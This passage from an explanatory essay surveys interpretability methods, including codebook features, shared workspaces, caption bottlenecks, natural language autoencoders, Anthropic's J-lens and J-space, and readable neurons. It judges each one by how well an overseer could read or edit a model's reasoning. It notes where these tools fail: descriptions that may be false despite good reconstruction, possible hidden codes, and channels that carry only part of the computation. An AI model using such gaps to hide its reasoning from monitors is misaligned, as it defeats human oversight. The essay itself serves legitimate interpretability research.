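Tamkin and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial language whose structure they knew. An imaginary machine moves between 100 numbered states, going from each state to one of ten others with equal probability. A small transformer reads the state numbers one digit at a time and predicts the next digit. In the model they examined, every attention head and feed-forward layer could pass on one code at a time. Some codes stood for a single state, such as one that switched on at the "0" of state 40. Others stood for a state together with the first digit of the next one. There were 686 such combinations, far too many for each to have its own neuron in a feed-forward layer, which had only 128. The codes detected particular states with an average precision of 97%, compared with about 70% for the best matching neurons.

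The researchers then replaced the codes for one state with those for another in several feed-forward layers at once, and the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to what would follow the new state. Changing the codes in a single layer had a much smaller effect, apparently because the network stores the same information in several places. An overseer who edited one code and saw little change could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was not using it.

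Other codes were less tidy, and the researchers found no pattern in some of them. In the later layers, several states often shared a code, and these states mostly had similar probabilities for the next digit. These codes may represent the prediction of the next digit more than the current state.

The team also trained two models on real text, a one-layer model of children's stories with 21 million parameters and the Wikipedia model with 410 million. They interpreted codes by collecting passages in which they were active, and found codes for months of the year, names beginning with B, fighting and football. Codes are easier to interpret this way than neurons because a code is either on or off, while a neuron's weak activations can carry information that a reader would dismiss as noise. The position of a code can still be misleading. A code for fighting might switch on at the word "the" but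 not at the "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the network stores information at one token and retrieves it later.

To steer the model, the researchers looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of a passage and kept those that seemed to follow a topic. They switched these codes on at every token while the model generated text. The table gives the percentage of passages generated by the Wikipedia model that mentioned the topic, according to a simple word-based classifier.

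| Topic | No steering | One code replaced in each codebook | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55 | 75 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90 |
| Songs | 20 | 32.5 | 85 |

The code was on from the first token, but the topic often appeared only many words into the text, at a point where it fitted. So the codes seem to influence a passage's subject without forcing particular words into it. The researchers steered only topics, not sentiment, style or the logic of an argument. Gao and colleagues consider the method's behaviour in larger models an open question.

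Whether the codes and tokens determine everything that later layers receive depends on where the codebooks are. Each codebook sits just before a layer's output joins the residual stream. If both attention and the feed-forward networks have codebooks, the stream at any token is the sum of that token's embedding and the vectors contributed by a finite list of codes. The tokens and their codes are then a strict bottleneck at every layer. But the language models in the steering experiments had codebooks only on the attention heads, and their feed-forward networks added outputs to the stream without restriction, so the codes were a partial channel.

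### A small shared memory

In a theoretical paper in 2017, Yoshua Bengio proposed another narrow channel, the "consciousness prior". The idea borrows from theories in which attention selects a few items from a large amount of unconscious processing and makes them available to the rest of the mind. Bengio suggested that a network might learn the sort of abstract concepts people express in language if it had to work with only a few selected elements at a time, since a typical sentence relates only a few concepts.

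Goyal, Didolkar, Bengio and colleagues (2021) built and tested a network of this general kind in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. Positions in their network exchange information through a workspace of a few memory slots instead of attending to each other directly. At each layer, each slot produces a query and each position produces a key, and the better the two match, the more the position writes to the slot. The weights for each slot add up to one, so positions compete for space. In a stricter version, only the few best-matching positions can write to a slot. Every position then reads from the updated slots and adds what it reads to its own state.

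Positions can pass information to each other only through the slots. But each position also keeps its own state from layer to layer, and the computation done on that state is not restricted. The workspace is therefore not a strict bottleneck between the input and the output.

The tests were small and mostly visual, including recognising equilateral triangles made of dots, answering questions about coloured shapes, predicting the paths of bouncing balls and playing Atari games. In tracking a hidden object through a video, the workspace raised accuracy from 70.8% to 71.3%, a gain about the size of the reported error margins. In the bouncing-ball test, direct communication scored 0.28 on a measure of how well the model kept different balls apart, while a workspace scored 0.15 with two slots, 0.92 with five and 0.35 with ten. A narrow channel can evidently help a network organise its computation,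 but the best width may be hard to guess in advance.

Goyal and colleagues measured performance and looked at how the modules divided the work. When the model drew rows of handwritten digits, for instance, one module handled the digits and others the background. An overseer can learn little about legibility from this work, because the main experiments did not test whether a person could read the slots. The slots hold vectors of continuous numbers, so they are hard to read for the same reason as the residual stream. The J-space in Claude, by contrast, formed without a workspace design, and researchers can read it because its directions correspond to words.

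### Passing only words

Text solves the problem of naming, because people can already read it. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) uses text to classify images. For most datasets, a frozen vision-language model with two billion parameters writes five captions per image, prompted to describe colours, shapes, textures and parts. Software then deletes any class name or wider category, so the captions for a photograph of a cardinal cannot contain the word "cardinal". A separate text classifier, which never receives the image, scores the possible classes for each caption separately and averages the scores over the five.

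The captions are a strict bottleneck because the classifier receives nothing else, but they can carry far more information than the task requires. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits, so a caption of 100 tokens could carry more than 1,500 bits, while naming one of 200 bird species takes fewer than 8. The extra capacity could hold information in word choice or word order that a reader would not notice. Training does not push the captioner to use this capacity, because its weights are frozen. Cagliyan and colleagues therefore call the design leakage-free by construction. This is probably too strong. A captioner that recognises a species may describe it in characteristic phrases, including features from its training data that the photograph does not show, and the classifier can learn to use those phrases.

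To find out which phrases matter, the researchers deleted a phrase from a caption and measured how far the score of the correct class fell. They also took the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong in each dataset, added the top-ranked phrase for the true class to every caption, and ran the classifier again. Accuracy on the birds rose from 41.7% to 55.5%, with similar gains on two other datasets. The classifier clearly responds to the words, but choosing the added phrase required knowing the right answer. A user who corrected a false statement about a bird's wings without knowing the species might not improve accuracy as much.

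*Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an ordinary concept layer and adds a language model after it. On labelled datasets, a network scores each concept, and software turns every score above 0.5 into a phrase such as "wing color: black". A conventional classifier uses the numerical scores to shortlist likely classes. A frozen large language model then receives the phrases and worked examples for each shortlisted class, and picks one of those classes. The result therefore depends on the numerical scores as well as the phrases, because the language model cannot choose the correct class if the classifier leaves it off the shortlist.

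This design allows a kind of correction that the original concept bottleneck did not. In one example, the system mistook a crested auklet for a rhinoceros auklet, partly because its concept layer had the wrong colours for the eye and bill. A user could get the right answer by correcting the colours, by mentioning the forward-curving feather on the bird's head, which was not on the concept list, or just by telling the system to compare all the concepts and not rely on one or two.

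The third correction is useful in practice but somewhat awkward for interpretability, because the answer changed while the concepts stayed the same. A person who had read the concepts could not have predicted the answer from them. The stage after the concepts is a 70-billion-parameter model with information about birds beyond those concepts, unlike the small second stage in Koh and colleagues' model. It writes an analysis before answering, but that analysis may not reflect the actual computation.

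### Adding named concepts to a sparse autoencoder

The designs so far require training a new model or assembling a new system. Understanding an existing model requires something that can be attached to it. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) start with a sparse autoencoder on the image-processing part of a vision-language model and try to make the autoencoder's features more useful.

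They first measured the interpretability and steerability of each of its 65,536 neurons. For interpretability, they compared the images that activated the neuron with the images that a separate model associated with various phrases, and scored the best match. For steerability, they gave the system a blank white image, forced the neuron to a high value and asked for a one-word description. The steerability score was the similarity between that word and the neuron's label.

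About 19% of the neurons were above average in both interpretability and steerability. Since 39% were above average in interpretability and 44% in steerability, about 17% would be above average in both if the two properties were unrelated. In this autoencoder, knowing that a neuron has a clear meaning is almost no help in predicting whether forcing it will produce that meaning in the output. The autoencoder also lacked many concepts, covering 96% of a list of about 1,200 visual concepts but only 28% of 20,000 common English words.

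To fix this, the team deleted the roughly 35,500 neurons with the lowest combined scores and added new ones for missing concepts that a user had requested. Three losses train the new neurons. The first rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation, because deleting neurons makes the reconstruction worse. The second trains each new neuron to match the scores that a separate vision-language model gives its concept. The third feeds the reconstructed activation back through the concept encoder and checks that the same concepts come out, so that changing a neuron should change the activation in the intended way.

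Kulkarni and colleagues report average improvements of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. Steerability rose by 27.5% and 14.0% in two models that answer questions about images, but by only 2.1% in one that generates them. Much of the improvement seems to come from deleting low-scoring neurons. In the model with the largest gain in steerability, the average interpretability score rose from 0.154 to 0.244, but the surviving old neurons already scored 0.238. Their steerability was 0.263, slightly above the complete system's 0.261. Removing the lowest scores raises an average, and the team chose which neurons to remove using the same kinds of scores. The new concept neurons had clearer meanings than the old ones, with an interpretability score of 0.323, but they steered less well than the survivors. Their more certain benefit is that a user can ask for a concept and get a neuron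 trained for it.

### Translating activations into English and back

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues need no list of concepts. The model that writes the description, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word's embedding. The reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation, learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes descriptions, and training makes those that allow a better reconstruction more likely. The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

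FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. To start the training off in readable prose, the team first trained both models on summaries that Claude wrote of the texts behind the activations. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To check whether the finished autoencoders were using a hidden code, the team paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse. These changes should have badly disrupted a code that depended on exact wording,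 so most of the information probably lies in what the text means.

The text can be wrong even when the reconstruction is good. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, by starting an autoencoder from deliberately false summaries. After reinforcement learning, it reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one with a normal start, although a judge model found 99.3% of its claims implausible. Even with the normal start, only 7.6% of claims were plausible after reinforcement learning, down from 21% before. The post suggests that a little true information may be enough, especially about the last token, which the false summaries usually still quoted correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the last token, reached 0.67. False claims might also vary with the text in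 regular ways that the reconstructor learns to decode.

These were small autoencoders with limited training data, and Anthropic's did better. According to the post, the one for Claude Opus 4.6 made plausible claims about themes 64% of the time and about details 24%, but its FVE was lower, at 0.61. A good reconstruction is poor evidence that the description is true.

Descriptions of a model's activations can still reveal information missing from its answers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, extracts from old books and essays by English learners. They asked it to identify the blogger's age group, the book's period or the learner's native language, phrasing each question 32 ways. For nearly every phrasing, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the original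 text. Its activations apparently represented facts about the writers that it could not use when asked directly.

Scores on all the researchers' tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the methods the model used on maths problems. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that details which help reconstruction gradually displace those that would help an auditor. In the extreme, a description could just repeat the text that produced the activation. The researchers reduced false claims by having a judge model reward true statements and penalise false ones during a short final phase of training. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can also check only claims about the text. An overseer mostly wants to know about the model's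 own reasoning, but there are no known answers to check those claims against.

### Explainers that predict what the model will do

An explainer can also learn by predicting behaviour instead of reconstructing activations. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), an encoder reduces a model's activations to a few active concepts, and a decoder predicts the text that follows using only those concepts. The training data is ordinary web text, which needs no labels. Many concepts tend to fall out of use during training, so an extra loss keeps them active. Without this loss, the concepts' interpretability levelled off or fell. Further training then teaches the decoder to answer a user's questions about the model, again using only the concepts.

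*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay that accompanies the work, argues that an explainer must learn something about how a model works inside to predict it well, and that the narrow channel between encoder and decoder makes some of that knowledge available to people. On this view, sparse features are useful mainly because a person can inspect them, and structured statements such as logical formulas might eventually replace them. The essay also proposes rewarding the explainer for how well a human performs with its help, which would reward usefulness more directly than reconstruction does. But the decoder is still a language model with general knowledge, so a sensible answer could come from that knowledge rather than from the concepts it received.

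### The bottleneck is in the explanation

All these attachments share a weakness, which is that they constrain the explanation but not the original model's computation. In a natural language autoencoder, the description is a strict bottleneck for the reconstruction because the reconstructor receives nothing else. But the original model computes its answer from the original activation, and would give the same answer if the description were wrong or missing. The same holds for the concepts in a predictive decoder, and for a sparse autoencoder whenever people use it only to read activations.

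The problem remains even when the reconstruction score is high. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and a small part of that could decide what the model does. The autoencoder also reads only one layer, while useful information may be in others. Bazzani and Mossing found that for some models trained to keep a secret word, activations from earlier layers revealed the word more reliably than those from the layer the autoencoder was trained on. An explainer must also keep working when developers change its model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning causes little loss in reconstruction, which is encouraging, but the result again covers only reconstruction.

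An explanation can nonetheless describe something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and added the resulting vector to the model, as they had for the couplet about the rabbit. This made odd answers much more common. The edit added no mention of odd numbers, so this is better evidence than the rhyme with "mouse", where the edited text contained the word the researchers hoped to produce. But the edit changed the answers only because the researchers put the vector into the model by hand.

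In principle, the reconstruction could replace the original activation at every token. The later layers would then depend on the text, making the description a real bottleneck at that layer. This would require writing a paragraph for every token, and Bazzani and Mossing already think reading every token of a long transcript this way takes too much compute. The model would also be running on approximate activations and would probably need retraining, as Tamkin and colleagues' models did with their codes. Caption bottlenecks avoid this problem because the classifier has only ever worked from text, but Cagliyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain an existing image model.

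## The case for finding: the J-space in language models

An attached explainer puts a model's activations into a format that the model itself doesn't use. The finders argue that capable language models already have a readable format for part of their reasoning, so researchers can look for it in the models people use instead of designing one. Their best evidence is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and on Opus 4.5.

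The team looked for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some point, even if it never does. They chose these directions only for this link to the model's output, then found that the model also uses them for reasoning steps it doesn't write down.

### Deriving the Jacobian lens

Suppose someone adds a tiny vector δ to the residual stream at layer l and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final-layer vector at that position and at later ones. If δ is small enough, the effect is linear:

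change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t) δ, for t′ ≥ t

The matrix in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the effect of each coordinate at layer l on each coordinate at the end. Multiplying the result by the unembedding matrix W_U turns it into changes in word scores.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what an activation generally inclines the model to say with how the model uses that activation in that prompt. Suppose one direction stands for basketball, and we nudge the model's activations along it in three prompts. The table gives invented changes in the scores of three words.

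| The prompt asks for | "basketball" | "five" | "orange" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sport | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The number of players on court per team | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| The colour of the ball | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1.67 | 1 | 1 |

Anyone who had only the prompt about players would label the direction "five". The average gives the right label, and with more prompts that use the direction in other ways, "five" and "orange" would sink towards zero while "basketball" stayed ahead. Gurnee and colleagues average over a thousand prompts, and within each prompt over starting positions t and all positions t′ from there on:

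J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

This gives one square matrix per layer. To read an activation h, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces all the later layers with that matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

Here, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its unembedding. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a researcher reads the few highest-scoring tokens. Each row of W_U J_l corresponds to one token and is a direction in the residual stream, called the J-lens vector for that token.

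In one test, Claude had to copy out a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" topped the readout in a range of layers. When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Without such instructions, the target words almost never appeared. Telling the model to ignore a concept also brought it into the readout, though much less often than telling it to think about the concept.

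If J_l is set to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the J-lens becomes an older method called the logit lens. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, as if directions meant the same thing throughout the model. This is roughly true near the end and less so earlier. The tuned lens, also an older method, fits a matrix for each layer but trains it to match the model's final output. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the drawback in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic asked him to write. A regression learns whatever tends to follow from an activation. If "France" in the middle of a question about capitals usually leads to "Paris" at the end, the tuned lens may read "France" as "Paris" and skip the step the researcher wanted to see. The Jacobian instead measures the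 effect of an infinitesimal nudge, which is too small to set off that further computation.

The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens seems to come mostly from taking later words into account. Nanda points out that in Anthropic's own comparisons, a J-lens that considers only one output position does just mildly better than the logit lens. A fact the model has looked up may not be its next word but could easily appear in the next sentence.

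Another drawback of plain averaging is that it includes very noisy derivatives from some positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations at each layer into clusters, fit a Jacobian to each cluster, and learn weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. Their "J++ lens" is still one matrix per layer, and in their tests it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

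### The J-space and the coordinate swap

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors may be able to produce any activation at all. If every combination counted, the J-space would simply be the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore admit only combinations of a few vectors, none with a negative weight:

h_J = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

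The J-space is the set of all points that can be reached by combining at most k J-lens vectors. Usually k is 25 or less, about the number of these vectors found to be meaningfully active at once. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and the rest of the activation lies outside it.

A readout alone is no better than a probe, since the model might not use what the researcher reads. To test for use, the team exchange one concept for another. They put the J-lens vectors of the two words side by side in a matrix V and compute

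c = V⁺h, then h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It gives the two numbers in c, which are the amounts of each vector in h, and σ swaps those numbers. Suppose that

h = 3v_spider + 0.5v_ant + r

where r is the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors. After the swap,

h′ = 0.5v_spider + 3v_ant + r

and r, which makes up nearly all of a real activation, is the same as before.

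The team tried this on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the readout at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer became 6. Nobody had trained Claude to respond to such edits, whereas the Guide Labs team had to train Steerling-8B further before its concepts responded well to edits below the concept module.

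### Reports, hidden steps and reuse

The definition of the J-lens more or less guarantees some effect on what a model says. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the answer, and swapping it for "rugby" made the model say "Rugby". They repeated this across fourteen categories, including animals and countries, choosing replacements from outside the model's ten most likely answers. The replacement reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

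Another experiment had a less predictable result. The team told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They had added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the activations at the user's message. In most trials, the model named the implanted concept when its reply reached the point of answering the question, and not before. A J-lens vector can therefore be present in the activations without forcing the model to write the corresponding word.

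The swap in the spider example might have changed the answer directly, without the model going through the animal, if the vector for "spider" overlapped with the one for "8" and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6". To test this, the researchers took 50 factual questions that each require an unstated intermediate fact and compared swapping the intermediate with swapping the answer itself, at different depths. If the intermediate worked only because its vector contained part of the answer's, both swaps would take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. On the same questions, swapping the intermediate for a randomly chosen alternative of the same kind made the matching answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results are strong evidence that the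 models use the intermediate causally, although an overseer who tried to correct Sonnet or Opus this way would fail about three times in ten.

Some other swaps are harder to explain away, because the intermediate is not a fact that the model could have stored next to the answer. Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "night" with the words "the coming fight". "Fight" was already in the readout at the start of the second line. Swapping it for "light" produced "the morning light", so the edit changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. In another test, the prompt gave the model a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and described the latest outcome as having made it happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, the readout contained words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and exchanging them reversed the next choice. Nanda found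 this example particularly convincing because he saw no good reason for a full stop to represent "switch" unless the model was going to use it.

In longer calculations, the results of the steps appear in the readout in the order the model needs them. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 had 21 at the top of the readout first, then 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the last layers. The team found the same order when they edited activations at each depth to see which ones mattered.

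Another experiment tested whether different parts of the model can use the same vector. If they can, replacing "France" with "China" should change the answer correctly whether the question is about the capital, the language or the continent, and for that pair it did. The full test had sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, with twelve swaps for each, or 192 in total. The swap gave the right new answer in 76 cases, about 40%. At double strength it worked in 101, or 53%, but doubling makes the edit overshoot. With the amounts from the spider example, the coefficients would become −2 for "spider" and 5.5 for "ant", further apart than they were in the original activation.

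Most failures occurred when the original concept was barely present in the readout before the edit. Country names were the most strongly present and swapped most reliably, and number words were the weakest on both counts. This may be because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them in the shared format but along directions that don't match the vectors for tokens such as "three". An overseer would want to know which, because a better lens could fix the mismatch but could not find numbers that were never in the shared format.

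### Where it is and how much it holds

The J-space has useful contents only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers just match the word the model is about to produce. Within the useful band, the same concept often stays at the top of the readout over several neighbouring tokens, as one would expect of a topic or a plan.

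The early noise might mean only that the lens doesn't work there, since it has to summarise many more layers. To check this without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two country names and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly between the two countries as the blend changed. From around the 38% point, it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. So something does change in the model at that depth, but earlier layers could still hold reportable content in a form the lens misses.

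To estimate capacity, the team added J-lens vectors to a reconstruction of each activation until the next vector improved it no more than a random direction would. The typical count was about 25. That count overstates the number of separate ideas, because one word can activate several related vectors. After the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the readout also contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared anywhere in the band, and only one or two at any single layer.

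These vectors never explain more than 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions explain, but their connections to the rest of the model are unusually strong. Within the band, the feed-forward networks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, while they treat the output directions of individual neurons much like random ones. Switching off the 1% of attention heads that most faithfully copy J-lens vectors from one token position to another reduced the rate at which the model reported an implanted thought from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't lower it.

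The J-space is therefore a partial channel, not a strict bottleneck. Later layers receive the whole residual stream, including the 90% or more of its variance that the J-space does not explain. The swaps show that variance is a poor guide to importance, but nothing in the architecture stops the rest of the stream from affecting the output. For example, Claude kept writing fluent Spanish after the researchers overwrote "Spanish" with "French".

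The readable part is also hard to interpret in places. A concept without a single-token name may not show up at all, or may show up in pieces, with "prompt" and "injection" appearing separately, for example. The readout is an unordered list, so a reader who finds "user", "model" and "trick" in it can't tell who is tricking whom. The Anthropic team sometimes couldn't make sense of the top words.

### Why a readable format might form

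Nanda expected something like this before he read the paper. A model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 in one forward pass must carry the 7 from the layer that computes it to the layer that doubles it. The residual stream is the only route between layers, so the 7 must be there, probably represented as a direction.

Nanda argues that different parts of a model would share one direction for a concept because many circuits reuse it. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and other associations at the word "Jordan", before later text determines which of them is relevant. Many later circuits may need "basketball", and many other names lead to it. If every circuit that writes the concept used a different direction, every circuit that reads it would have to recognise all of them. Nanda compares a consistent direction to a clear interface between software modules. By the same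 reasoning, if only one circuit writes a piece of information and only one reads it, the two could use a direction that no other circuit uses, which the J-lens might miss.

It is more surprising that these directions line up with words. Nanda treats the shared format as a coordination problem. Any direction for "basketball" would work, as long as all the circuits use the same one. Each training example adjusts only a few of those circuits, and may push them towards somewhat arbitrary directions. But in many examples the model eventually has to output "basketball", and those examples all push towards the direction that produces the word. Over training, these pushes add up while the others cancel. Gurnee and colleagues make a related argument based on what language models have to do. They argue that a common format lets a model write an intermediate result once for many processes to read, which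 helps it chain steps of reasoning and answer questions about its own processing.

Both explanations came alongside or after the discovery, and neither has been tested directly. The J-space is present, and the model relies on it, before developers train the model to act as an assistant. Nobody has established when it appears during pretraining, whether it appears suddenly, or whether small models have one.

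### A replication on an open model

Anthropic gave Nanda an early draft, and he and two of his students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. Even for a model with 397 billion parameters, making a rough lens from four prompts took about an hour on eight processors. Researchers can therefore apply the method to a new model quickly, without a training run or a list of concepts.

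Nanda considers the core claims replicated. Reading and swapping concepts worked on multilingual prompts, and telling the model to hold something in mind worked moderately well. Swaps only weakly affected what the model reported. The layers formed bands somewhat like Claude's, but there were more of them and they were less distinct.

The tests of hidden reasoning gave weaker results. Swapping the intermediate fact in two-step questions had some effect, but swapping the answer always had a larger one, as one would expect if the intermediate fact mattered only because it resembled the answer. Nanda suspects the questions his team could use were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that the model may connect in a single step. He thinks a weaker model or a mistake by the experimenters could explain why the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and both explanations are plausible.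 But the finders' best evidence that a model reasons through the J-space comes from experiments of these kinds, and so far mainly from those on Claude.

Nanda is also unconvinced by some finer claims about the structure of the J-space, because the results may have other explanations or may not hold in other models. He questions, for instance, the finding that Claude uses English concepts when it answers in Chinese. English tokens might have somewhat larger output vectors, which would raise their ranking regardless of what the model was doing. He regards the J-lens as a noisy approximation to a real working memory and expects auditors to use it mainly to generate hypotheses.

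Nanda and his students also found that a few Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's readout when a sentence was ambiguous, a result that isn't in Anthropic's paper. A single Chinese token can hold a whole phrase. Given the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," the model normally recognised the joke, but when the researchers pushed its activations away from those tokens, it praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast. This is a preliminary result on hand-picked prompts, and simply removing the tokens had little effect. If it holds up, the J-space may contain information about which operation a model is about to perform, as well as the facts it is working on.

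In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers language models towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but together steer towards an unrelated one. The effect of a direction can therefore depend on its strength and on which other vectors are added with it. The J-lens cannot detect this because it measures only the effects of tiny changes. Hewitt optimised his vectors to behave this way, so his results don't show that J-lens vectors do, but they are a good reason to trust a label more after a full-sized swap has confirmed it.

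### The comparison with the brain

The "global workspace" in the Anthropic paper's title comes from a neuroscience theory of the kind behind Bengio's consciousness prior, in which a few selected items become available to the rest of the brain. Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the best-known version. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they accept much of the comparison between the J-space and a global workspace. The J-space holds what the model can report and excludes most routine processing. Many parts of the model read from it and write to it, and the same contents serve many purposes. Dehaene and Naccache find it most interesting that training produced this without anyone asking for it, and suggest that a workspace may be a general solution to the problem of flexible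 processing.

They also list several differences. In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, a sudden transition that they call ignition. In their first draft, they objected that Anthropic had not demonstrated this. Anthropic later added an experiment with blended country names that partly answers this objection, though they still consider the question open. They also thought that 25 concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory, until the experiments with word lists suggested that the J-space holds only a few coherent ideas.

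Two other differences come from the architecture. The brain's workspace sustains its contents through loops, while a transformer passes information through its layers once per token, so its nearest equivalents to loops are its depth and the text it has already written. The theory also predicts neurons dedicated to the workspace, whereas the J-space is a set of directions across the same units that carry everything else. This second difference probably matters most in practice for an overseer, because there is no separate component to attach a monitor to.

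### Readable neurons

Ordinary training may produce other readable structures besides the J-space. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues reported that individual neurons were hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Work from 2026 suggests that much of this difficulty came from how researchers examined the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in the feed-forward networks describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and using them doesn't require training a second network.

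When one of these neurons is active, it adds a multiple of its fixed output vector to the residual stream. Earlier researchers mostly labelled a neuron by the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead used the J-lens to put the output vector into words. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though its inputs alone suggest two unrelated functions.

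In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved a neuron's output to a different layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which fits Nanda's argument for consistent directions. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually took changes to many neurons, though the neurons involved generally represented related concepts. In their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

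Cammarata, at the interpretability company Goodfire, reached a similar view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single job. He also retrained an old image model with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn. He had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the model's last layer, but after the retraining, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

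In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. A judge model could use the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is encouraging, but a description doesn't need to be very precise to pass this test.

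inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, holding the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. As the Gemma 3 models grew, the share of neurons that they needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, because the larger models have so many more. This doesn't contradict the claim that single neurons are readable, but it does affect how much an overseer would have to read. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the strongest 7.8% comes to 320 neurons in every layer for every token, whereas the J-space in Claude typically has about 25 active words.

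## Written reasoning as a bottleneck nobody fully designed

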